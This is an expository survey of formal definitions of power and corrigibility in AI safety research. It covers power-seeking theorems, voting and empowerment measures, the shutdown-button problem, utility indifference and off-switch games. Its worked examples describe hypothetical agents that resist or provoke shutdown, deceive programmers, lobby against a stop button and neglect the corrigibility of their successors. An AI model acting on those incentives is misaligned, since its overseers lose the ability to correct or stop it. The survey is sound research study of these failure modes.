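As early as September 2021, Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI, that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from very capable AI. He based this partly on the paper itself. If maximizing most objectives leads to seeking power, it might be better to build systems that do not maximize an objective at all.

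The researcher Richard Ngo had argued in online exchanges with Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. He compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill at a simple task but isn't. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, would not take over the world. Turner answered at the time that physicists learn from idealized models such as spherical cows, and that one should understand the simplified problem before adding complications.

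Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random. Their result applies to procedures that one can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the goal. Examples include an agent that considers a few plans at random and carries out the best of them, and one that usually, but not always, picks the better option. If more settings of the parameter lead to outcomes that require staying in operation than to shutdown, most settings will lead the agent to stay in operation, even though it never finds the optimal policy.

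Turner later agreed with Ngo, and said that not listening to him on this point had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful. He now thinks the original paper mistakes the role of reward. Its theorems assume that the agent tries to maximize reward, but in practice developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else or have no single goal. He has added disclaimers to the paper, though he remains proud of it. He considers the 2022 paper better for explaining the concern to other machine learning researchers, because it might at least apply to realistic agents.

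He has not withdrawn the theorems or the definition of POWER. He still thinks we can learn something from them about agents that plan by ranking possible outcomes by their own preferences, but not about how the reward functions used in training will affect what agents do.

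## Other formal definitions of power and where they disagree

Critics of POWER mostly compared it with their own sense of what power is, but one can also compare it with definitions written for other purposes. Logicians came to trust the 1936 definitions of calculability partly because they all picked out the same functions. The definitions of power by game theorists, political scientists and artificial life researchers do not agree in this way.

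### Voting

In a weighted vote, each member has a number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Suppose Ann has 50 votes, Ben has 49, Carl has 1, and the quota is 51. Ann can pass a proposal with the help of either Ben or Carl, but Ben and Carl together have only 50 votes. Ben can therefore do nothing that Carl cannot, although their vote counts make Ben seem almost as powerful as Ann and Carl seem almost powerless.

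In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index that takes this into account. Members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota gets the credit. Each member's share of power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member gets the credit. If Ann joins first, the credit goes to whoever joins second. If she joins second or third, it goes to her. She gets the credit in four of the six orders, and Ben and Carl get it in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

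The American lawyer John Banzhaf published a different index in 1965, which the British geneticist Lionel Penrose had anticipated in 1946. It ignores the order and counts, for each member, the winning groups that would lose if that member left. The winning groups are Ann and Ben, Ann and Carl, and all three people together. Ann is necessary in all three groups, and Ben and Carl are necessary in one each. That makes five cases, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

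The two indices always rank the members of a weighted vote in the same order, because someone with more votes can replace someone with fewer in any winning group without making it lose. Their numbers differ because they formalize different ideas of power. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argued in 1998 that the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, while Banzhaf's measures influence over whether the proposal passes. When the other two members vote by tossing coins, Ann's vote decides the outcome three times in four, while Ben's and Carl's each decide it one time in four. Banzhaf's shares are these chances, rescaled to add up to 1.

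If the quota rises to 100, everyone has a veto and each member's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3, twice what Carl had before. But Carl's vote now matters only when Ann and Ben are both in favour. This happens one time in four, so Carl's vote matters as often as before. Carl has gained power if power means a share of the prize, but not if it means influence.

Both indices can assign zero power to a member who has many votes. In the mid-1960s the six members of the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a proposal together, but any one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes. The member with 21 votes could therefore never affect a result, and both indices give that member 0.

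### Power over people

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition in 1957 for the idea that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. If w is something A might do and x is something B might do, the amount of A's power is

P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w).

To adapt one of Dahl's examples, suppose a student has a 10% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 90% chance if the professor threatens to fail anyone who hasn't read it. The professor's power over the student in this respect is 0.8. Someone who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway.

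The formula leaves out what A wants. A baby whose crying raises the chance that its parents get up at night from 5% to 95% scores 0.9, more than the professor. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Dahl tried to rank US senators by comparing their positions with the outcomes of votes, and noticed that a chameleon, a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it, would rank first, although the Senate would have power over that senator.

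Philosophers call Dahl's subject "power over" and distinguish it from "power to", the ability to do or achieve things. Someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. A blackmailer in prison, for example, can do little but may have a lot of power over his victims. POWER is a kind of "power to", as Turner (TurnTrout) said in a talk. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, are closer to Dahl. They worry about teams of AI agents in which one agent's failure or hostility could ruin the results for all the others.

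### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for something that any animal or robot could usefully try to increase, whatever its body or needs. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person. They thought that all three bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had made a similar discovery when they began to pay attention to how many moves they had available.

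Counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore treated an agent's actions as a message to its own senses. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one can learn about one thing by observing another. Empowerment is

the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A,

where A is the agent's next n actions and S is what it senses after them. In a deterministic world where the agent can bring about k results that it can tell apart, the maximum is log₂ k. Two results give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. If two buttons both lead to the toss of the same coin, the result carries no information about which one the agent pressed, and its empowerment is 0.

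The definition of empowerment does not depend on goals. If an animal that lives in complete darkness can produce a flash that its eyes can see, its empowerment rises whether or not the flash is useful to it. There is some evidence that empowerment tracks something people care about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. But this may show only that people like to be in control of a task.

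Empowerment also has more than one formal definition. In Klyubin's definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a light comes on at random and determines which of two buttons leads to which of two rooms. An agent that must choose a button before seeing the light cannot control where it ends up, and if all it senses at the end is the room, its empowerment is 0. If it can see the light first, it can choose its room, which gives it 1 bit of control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) favours a later definition that allows the agent to react to what it observes. POWER also allows this, since a policy chooses an action for each state.

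### Two starting places

In one example, an agent at a fork must enter one of two rooms and stay there forever. In another, an agent in a lobby with two alcoves can stay in the lobby or step into an alcove, but if it steps into one, it must return to the lobby on the next step.

After any number of steps, the agent from the fork can be in either of two places, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The agent in the lobby can choose to be in any of three places, the lobby or either alcove, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

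For POWER, let each place have an independent reward between 0 and 1, as before. The fork's POWER is 2/3. A patient agent in the lobby does best by either staying there or alternating between the lobby and the better alcove, so on average it gets half the lobby's reward plus half the highest of the three rewards. The lobby's reward averages 1/2 and the highest of the three averages 3/4, so the lobby's POWER is (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8.

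The lobby therefore has more empowerment and the fork has more POWER. If the agent is impatient, with γ below 1/2, the lobby also has more POWER, because such an agent cares mostly about its next step. A lobby with a million alcoves has an empowerment of about 20 bits, but for a patient agent its POWER stays below 3/4, the POWER of a fork with three permanent rooms. The two measures disagree because empowerment depends on where the agent could be at one chosen moment, whereas POWER depends on the rewards it could go on collecting.

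Turner and colleagues write that POWER gives intuitive verdicts in situations where empowerment does not. Here, though, neither verdict is clearly more intuitive, because someone who wants to settle down would prefer the fork and someone who likes variety would prefer the lobby.

### Several players

Both measures treat other people as part of the environment. Stavrianos extended POWER to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project Turner supervised. There, a player's POWER is the highest expected reward they could get if everyone else's strategies stayed fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have. Turner had first thought of defining power as what someone could achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop them, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition, but decided this was not quite right.

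Stavrianos proved a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win might earn 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. If both players always choose rock, either could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can earn more than 1/2 on average, so the sum is 1.

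Adam Shimi commented that the result seemed to restate the obvious point that when one player plays better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first, because he expected the players' POWER to add up to the same total however they played. Shimi then realized he had misread what the definition holds fixed, and became a little more enthusiastic. This exchange is a small example of the paradox of adequate formalization. The theorem sounded trivial when Shimi put it in everyday words, and was informative only where the formal concept behaved differently from what even Turner expected.

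Oddly, as Stavrianos pointed out, improving one's play has no effect on one's own POWER but reduces that of one's opponents. A chess champion and a beginner who face the same opponent have the same POWER, because POWER depends on what the best possible play would achieve. Most people would say the champion has more power to win.

### Measuring human power for AI systems

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham wanted a measure of people's power that an AI system could compute and try to preserve. They presented a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it a year later. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with the probability C that a person would reach a goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power,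 in bits, is

log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals they might have,

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for combining goals from axioms. One is that adding an unreachable goal makes no difference, and another is that a person's powers in two unrelated parts of life add up. A third, which forces ζ to be greater than 1, is that reliable control of a few outcomes counts for more than unreliable control of many. They suggest setting ζ to 2.

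The probability C comes from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. POWER instead assumes optimal behaviour, so under that definition everyone has the power to win the lottery.

Allowing for mistakes also means that extra options can reduce power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person picks from a menu and makes mistakes more often when the menu is longer. Power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, that is 19. Adding options can never reduce POWER, because an optimal agent can ignore them.

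We can score the fork and the lobby again for a person who makes no mistakes, and add a third starting place. There the person chooses between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two permanent rooms, so there are four rooms in all. Each goal is to reach one of the rooms or alcoves, ζ is 2, and there is no discount for delay.

| Starting place | Empowerment | POWER (patient agent) | Heitzig and Potham |
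|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with two permanent rooms | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| Lobby with two alcoves | 1.58 bits | 0.625 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses | 1 bit | 0.617 | 0 bits |

The three measures produce three different rankings. The coin tosses have as much empowerment as the fork, because the final room shows which toss the agent chose. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the coin tosses score 0, because the squares of the four half-chances add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The fork and the lobby tie on that measure because it counts a goal as attained as soon as the person reaches it, however briefly they stay.

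Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that a lot of goal-attaining power guarantees some empowerment, which limits the disagreement in one direction. If someone can reliably attain each of several separate goals, an observer could learn a certain amount about their goal from what happens, and their empowerment is at least that amount.

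The reverse is false. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what the person can affect. In one setting, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, but can't reach any goal. Each move has eight options, including doing nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the other setting, the person can reach any of the four goals for certain, but there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher in the setting where the person can't reach any goal.

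POWER would make the same mistake. If the situation went on forever and each arrangement of the switches had its own independent reward, a patient person would score 128/129 with the switches and 5/6 with the goals. As with the sealed rooms of sheep and goats, the remedy is to choose rewards that ignore differences nobody cares about.

Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 random environments that contained no such irrelevant switches. Empowerment and the minimum computed from goal attainment had an average rank correlation of 0.58, so they put roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. The two scores were far from interchangeable, even in a comparison designed to favour agreement.

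Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of many people into one number, and they are open about the ethical choices this involves. With one setting of their formula, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one of them drops to 0, no increase in the other's power can make up for it. They do not measure how far one person can affect another's power, and suggest this for later work. This omission matters because helping one person can disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of them, but lowered the user's reward overall. Max Harms has proposed a measure of people's power as part of a definition of corrigibility.

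### Several concepts, a vague one or bad definitions

Some of these disagreements disappear once people say which kind of power they mean. One can say without contradiction that the blackmailer can do little and has great power over his victims, or that the higher quota improved Carl's share of the spoils but not his chance of deciding the vote. In these cases the word "power" covers several concepts, and a definition can be faithful to one of them and ignore the rest. Dahl began his 1957 paper by mentioning the suspicion that something with so many labels may be many things.

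The fork and the lobby are harder to explain in this way, because both are about "power to". The idea of being able to achieve a range of goals does not settle whether a place one can only visit counts as much as a place one can keep. This looks like open texture, and each formula settles the question as a by-product of its mathematics. Whether a ranking is right depends on what the measure is for. Someone designing a prison visit and someone choosing a home could reasonably rank the two places differently.

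The switches show a defect in empowerment as a measure of the ability to achieve goals. Nobody who understands the example thinks a person who can attain none of their goals is better able to achieve them than a person who can attain them all. Klyubin and his colleagues could answer that they set out to measure how much influence an agent has over what it perceives, and 9 bits is the correct value for that influence. The defect appears when others use the number as a measure of "power to".

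Because the definitions disagree, theorems do not carry over from one to another. Turner's theorems do not imply that optimal agents tend to seek power over people in Dahl's sense, and proving that would require additional assumptions about those people. A squeezing argument also cannot work for the everyday concept of power, because it would first require deciding whether influence over others counts, whether brief access counts, and which goals matter. Turing's readers accepted his decisions about what to ignore so readily that many stopped noticing them, but people still disagree about all three of these questions.

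## Corrigibility: the 2015 requirements and the first failed formula

Corrigibility is a recent idea, unlike power, which people argued about for centuries before anyone wrote a formula for it. Some of the people who first discussed corrigibility were also the first to try to formalize it. In May 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asked on Facebook what to call a concept he and his colleagues had been discussing. Robert Miles, now known for his videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning", from an old word for something that people can correct or reform. That October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on the subject, which was presented at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

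### The informal notion

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its makers consider a correction, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. Suppose an agent maximizes a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and its programmers realize that they should have given it a different one. Replacing U would usually lead to outcomes that score lower under U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, even if it fully understands what they had intended.

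The paper lists four things that a corrigible agent must do at the very least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must also be corrigible.

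Soares and colleagues reject the shortcut of adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and so would look for ways to do it that the programmers' definition of deception does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, rather than one that cannot act on the incentive.

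### From correction to a button

Soares and colleagues tried to formalize only a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They chose it because shutting a system down is a crude form of correction and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes this and acts again.

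The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes what they want in normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
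4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

This list leaves out much of the informal notion. The model lets programmers stop the agent but gives them no way to change its goals. Deception matters only if it affects the button, so an agent could meet all five requirements and lie about everything else. The list also omits the duty to repair safety measures. Finally, the model takes U_S as given, which the authors admit is unrealistic because a safe shutdown is hard to define.

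They also needed a formal stand-in for manipulation. In their proofs, a manipulative action is one that loses the agent some utility according to U_N but changes the probability of a press. They point out that this description includes some innocent actions. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and this might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button. The description also leaves out many real cases of manipulation.

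Requirement 3, however, has no counterpart among the four informal demands. People who imagine a machine that cooperates with being turned off don't usually worry that it might provoke them into turning it off. The worry arises once someone assigns shutdown a numerical value.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button, and to pay the agent a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 1/2. The agent can spend 1 unit to lower this chance to 1/10 or to raise it to 9/10. Its expected utility then depends on the reward as follows:

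| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press unlikely | Pay to make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward is 0, the agent uses resources to keep people away from the button. If it is 20, the agent uses resources to get them to press it, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that someone shuts it down. Only a reward close to 10, the value of normal operation, removes both incentives. But that value changes. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 1,000 from normal operation, a reward of 10 is far too low.

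### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, one of the 2015 paper's four authors, proposed in 2010 that the reward should adjust itself. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, describes this as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. The 2015 paper analyses a variation on his proposal.

If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S plus a correction f(a), which depends on the agent's first action a:

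f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the normal utility the agent can expect if it does a and nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | press, a] is the shutdown utility it can expect if someone presses it. The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and the second cancels what it would gain by shutting down.

One can check in three steps that the correction works as intended:

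1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_N | no press, a]. Call this N(a).
2. If someone does, it expects E[U_S | press, a] + f(a). The two shutdown terms cancel, which leaves N(a) again.
3. If p is the probability of a press after a, the agent's overall expectation is p × N(a) + (1 − p) × N(a) = N(a).

The result no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the agent will not give up any utility to change that probability. In the example in the table, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and either kind of interference is worth 9. Requirement 1 also holds. The correction does not depend on the agent's last action, so after a press the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest.

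An agent with the utility function U_N would also maximize exactly N(a) if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. The two agents behave identically until the button is pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". The agent may correctly assign a 99% probability to a press and still plan as if there will be none.

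### What the agent does with its indifference

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose that normal operation is worth 100, or 99 if the software includes a feature that halts the machinery when someone presses the button. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps running. With the feature, the correction is 99 − 0 = 99, and the agent expects 99 whether or not someone presses the button. Without it, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the agent expects 100 either way, so it leaves the feature out.

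A harsher penalty in U_S would not help, because the correction fully offsets every penalty. The agent will not give up even the smallest benefit to ensure that the systems it builds can be shut down, so requirement 4 fails. For the same reason, it would not give up anything to repair a broken button, although the informal notion requires it to.

The agent also gambles. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so N is 10, and the agent prefers to build the arm even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

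The same reasoning makes the agent accept terrible bets. Suppose it has 50 units and can stake them all on a 1 in 1,000 chance of having 100. On average the bet leaves it with 0.1 units. But if the agent first arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, it has won in every case where the button isn't pressed. N is 100 with the bet and 50 without it, so the agent accepts, and 999 times in 1,000 it loses everything and shuts down.

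This violates requirement 3, because the agent causes its own shutdown. Requirement 2 fails when the coin example is reversed, so that an arm already exists that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The agent then has an incentive to remove the arm. Similarly, if people tend to press the button after events that the agent counts as good news, the agent has an incentive to change those people.

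These failures are consistent with the proof that p disappears, which shows that the agent doesn't care how likely a press is. The agent can still care which outcomes a press goes with. The stand-in for manipulation was an action that is worse according to U_N, so it did not cover building the arm, which raises N.

### Why the problem stayed open

Soares and colleagues thought the gambling might be fixable. The formula measures how good things are in the cases where nobody presses the button. It could instead measure how good things would have been without the press, with everything else unchanged. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the coin would still have landed tails without the press, so the arm gains the agent nothing. They left the details to later work.

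They were more pessimistic about successors, because that failure comes from the requirements themselves. Read strictly, requirement 5 makes the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximizer until the shutdown button is pressed, and such an agent will not use resources to preserve a shutdown function that U_N does not value. Under requirement 4, it should. Someone would have to decide how many resources the agent may use to stay easy to shut down. There has to be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

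Arbital describes another attempt, in which the agent plans as if the shutdown button always had a 25% chance of being pressed, so it does care what happens after a press. But if an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The cases without a press, which have a weight of 75%, then contain no impact, so the agent acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%.

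Specifying the shutdown utility U_S was also difficult. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. If the agent has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. "Corrigibility" concluded that there might be no simple combination of U_N and U_S that works, and that a solution might have to give up utility maximization.

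Later work made the difficulty more precise. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this is costly, and that more patient agents will accept greater costs. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which proposes its own solution, says that earlier work had not specified any goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

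People learned something about the informal concept from the failed formula. "Do your job, and stay easy to switch off" sounds like one consistent instruction, and the conflict between its halves became visible only when someone wrote down what each would require of a utility function. This is the kind of discovery that the paradox of adequate formalization calls for, although Soares and colleagues never offered a formal definition of corrigibility. An agent that fails any of their five requirements is not corrigible, but one that meets all five might still lack something that belongs to the informal concept.

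### Deference from uncertainty

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observed that utility indifference at best gives an agent no reason to care about its off switch either way. They wanted an agent with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

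Stuart Russell, a co-author, later illustrated the game with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, a robot assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice approves only if she would like the hotel. That happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

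Asking is better because it replaces every bad outcome with 0 and leaves every good one unchanged. If the person always decides according to their own interests, a robot that assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes always does best by asking, even when it is fairly confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

The robot benefits from waiting only if Alice's press gives it information. If her answer were random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the better of the two. Occasional errors can also make asking a worse choice. If Alice answers wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth 15.4 in the first version of the example, which is still more than the 10 Rob would get without asking, so Rob asks. In the second version, asking is worth 36.4,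 which is less than the 40 from booking the hotel without asking, so Rob books it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the robot in their game cooperates as long as it expects the person to be right often enough, whereas the 2015 notion of corrigibility calls for a system to cooperate with what its creators regard as a correction, whether or not they are right.

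Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. The paper also acknowledges that the press is the only source of information in its game. With another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* adds that when the robot knows things the person does not, it sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Neth points out that the result also depends on how the robot makes decisions. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for instance, may prefer not to learn what Alice wants, because the answer could mislead it.

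### When the robot's model is wrong

Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected the idea of building an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, assuming that people can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist attempts to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it is uncertain only about how to pursue the wrong goal.

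Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this objection into a series of small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the robot receives the human's advice. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

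The faulty robot is still uncertain, and it still learns from the human's advice which of the two cases it is in. But in both cases it calculates that the risky action is better than the safe one, so the advice doesn't change its choice. The error and the dangerous case coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff per round. Even if every other round earned the maximum of 2, the human would lose an average of 0.6 per round.

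Carey then added a shutdown button that the human could use after the robot had begun the risky action. The faulty robot ignored it for the same reason, which violates the first of the 2015 requirements. The obvious patches did not solve the problem either:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This earns 0.9 on average. But if there is a path to the risky outcome that avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it.
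- If they add a large reward for shutting down, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it, and nobody gains anything.
- If they use a simple form of utility indifference, so that shutting down earns what the robot would otherwise have expected at that point, the result depends on trifles. The faulty robot lets the human shut it down if avoiding the button costs a little, but avoids the button if this brings a small gain, for example because the button's hardware is useful for something else.

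Carey, who later worked on indifference again with Tom Everitt, also considered keeping the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but its choice would then often be undefined. If the human broke every tie, the robot would defer whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

Carey chose the sign error and the loss of 50 to make the games come out badly, so the games are not evidence of how often such mistakes happen. They do show that the theorem about deference assumes the robot's description of the possible human preferences is right. A shutdown button is for situations where something has already gone wrong, possibly that description. Carey argues that the theorem would cover those situations only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning about all possible worlds and values is computationally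 infeasible. He suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module, and none to remove or ignore it, even if its beliefs and goals contained serious errors.

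## Corrigibility: the definitions proposed since 2015

The 2015 paper lists four informal demands on a corrigible agent and five formal requirements, but its own formula does not meet the formal requirements. Later authors have tried to meet these requirements, replace them, or work out their purpose. Their definitions are precise enough to prove theorems about, but they imply different answers in quite ordinary cases, such as whether an AI system should protect its owner from a swindler.

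### One word in two senses

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the formal list and looked for an agent that satisfies it. In his example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, which earn 2 each, or ten electric cars, which earn 1 each. The public eventually decides it wants no more petrol cars and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 for every new petrol car. If the agent doesn't lobby, the public presses the button after the sixth step. But the agent can build only nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press.

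The agent earns 20 for each step before the button is pressed and 10 for each step after. It loses 2 for each round of lobbying, so it gains about 8 if a round delays the press by one step. In Holtman's simulations, an agent that could delay the press by two steps with each round put it off until the factory closed. Such an agent obeys the button by switching to electric cars after a press, but it also works to keep people from pressing it.

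Increasing the reward for electric cars after the button is pressed removes the incentive to lobby only if the reward is exactly 2 per car. As with the fixed reward for shutting down, nobody can reliably set this value in advance, so Holtman follows Armstrong and has the agent calculate it when the button is pressed. He proves that his design satisfies all five requirements and a sixth of his own, as long as nothing in the agent's universe is strong enough to break its safety features. In later work he described an agent that provably satisfies all six but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

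The summary of Holtman's paper described a safety layer that "adds corrigibility" to arbitrarily advanced agents. Turner objected to this wording in an online discussion, arguing that Holtman had shown that an agent satisfies a formal property, which might or might not match corrigible behaviour in a given situation. He suggested marking the difference in writing, as he does with POWER and power. Holtman replied that mathematicians normally use a word in both its everyday and its defined sense and trust readers to tell them apart. He had assumed that researchers in the field took "corrigibility" to mean the 2015 list, but in late 2019 he found that they used it in many ways, and he has since tried to avoid the word in technical papers.

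Turner and Holtman also disagreed about whether an agent needs to tell a person pressing its stop button from a rock falling on it. Turner asked how an agent could do this. Holtman's agent stops at any press, because he doesn't trust a learned system to recognize people correctly in every emergency. This departs from the informal notion of corrigibility, which is about cooperating with people who want to correct the agent. But he has a good reason for it, since failing to stop for a person could be a disaster, while stopping for a rock is only a nuisance.

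### Whether the human will ask

A stop button protects people only if they press it when they need to. The 2015 requirements tell the agent not to interfere with the button, but they do not tell it to make sure that people know enough to decide. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include this in their definition. In their model, an AI system acts, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the system acts again. The system and any subagents it has built then either shut down or keep running. U is the value of the result to the human, with 0 as the neutral level. A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

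1. It is obedient, which means that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The word "do" means that we imagine someone making the request, whether or not it would have come about by itself.
2. It ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with it. They may also ask more often than that.
3. It is cautious, which means that the expected value of U if it shuts down is at least 0.

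Without the third condition, the system could satisfy the definition and still make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would never have a reason to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable system does not harm the human on average. The argument has three steps:

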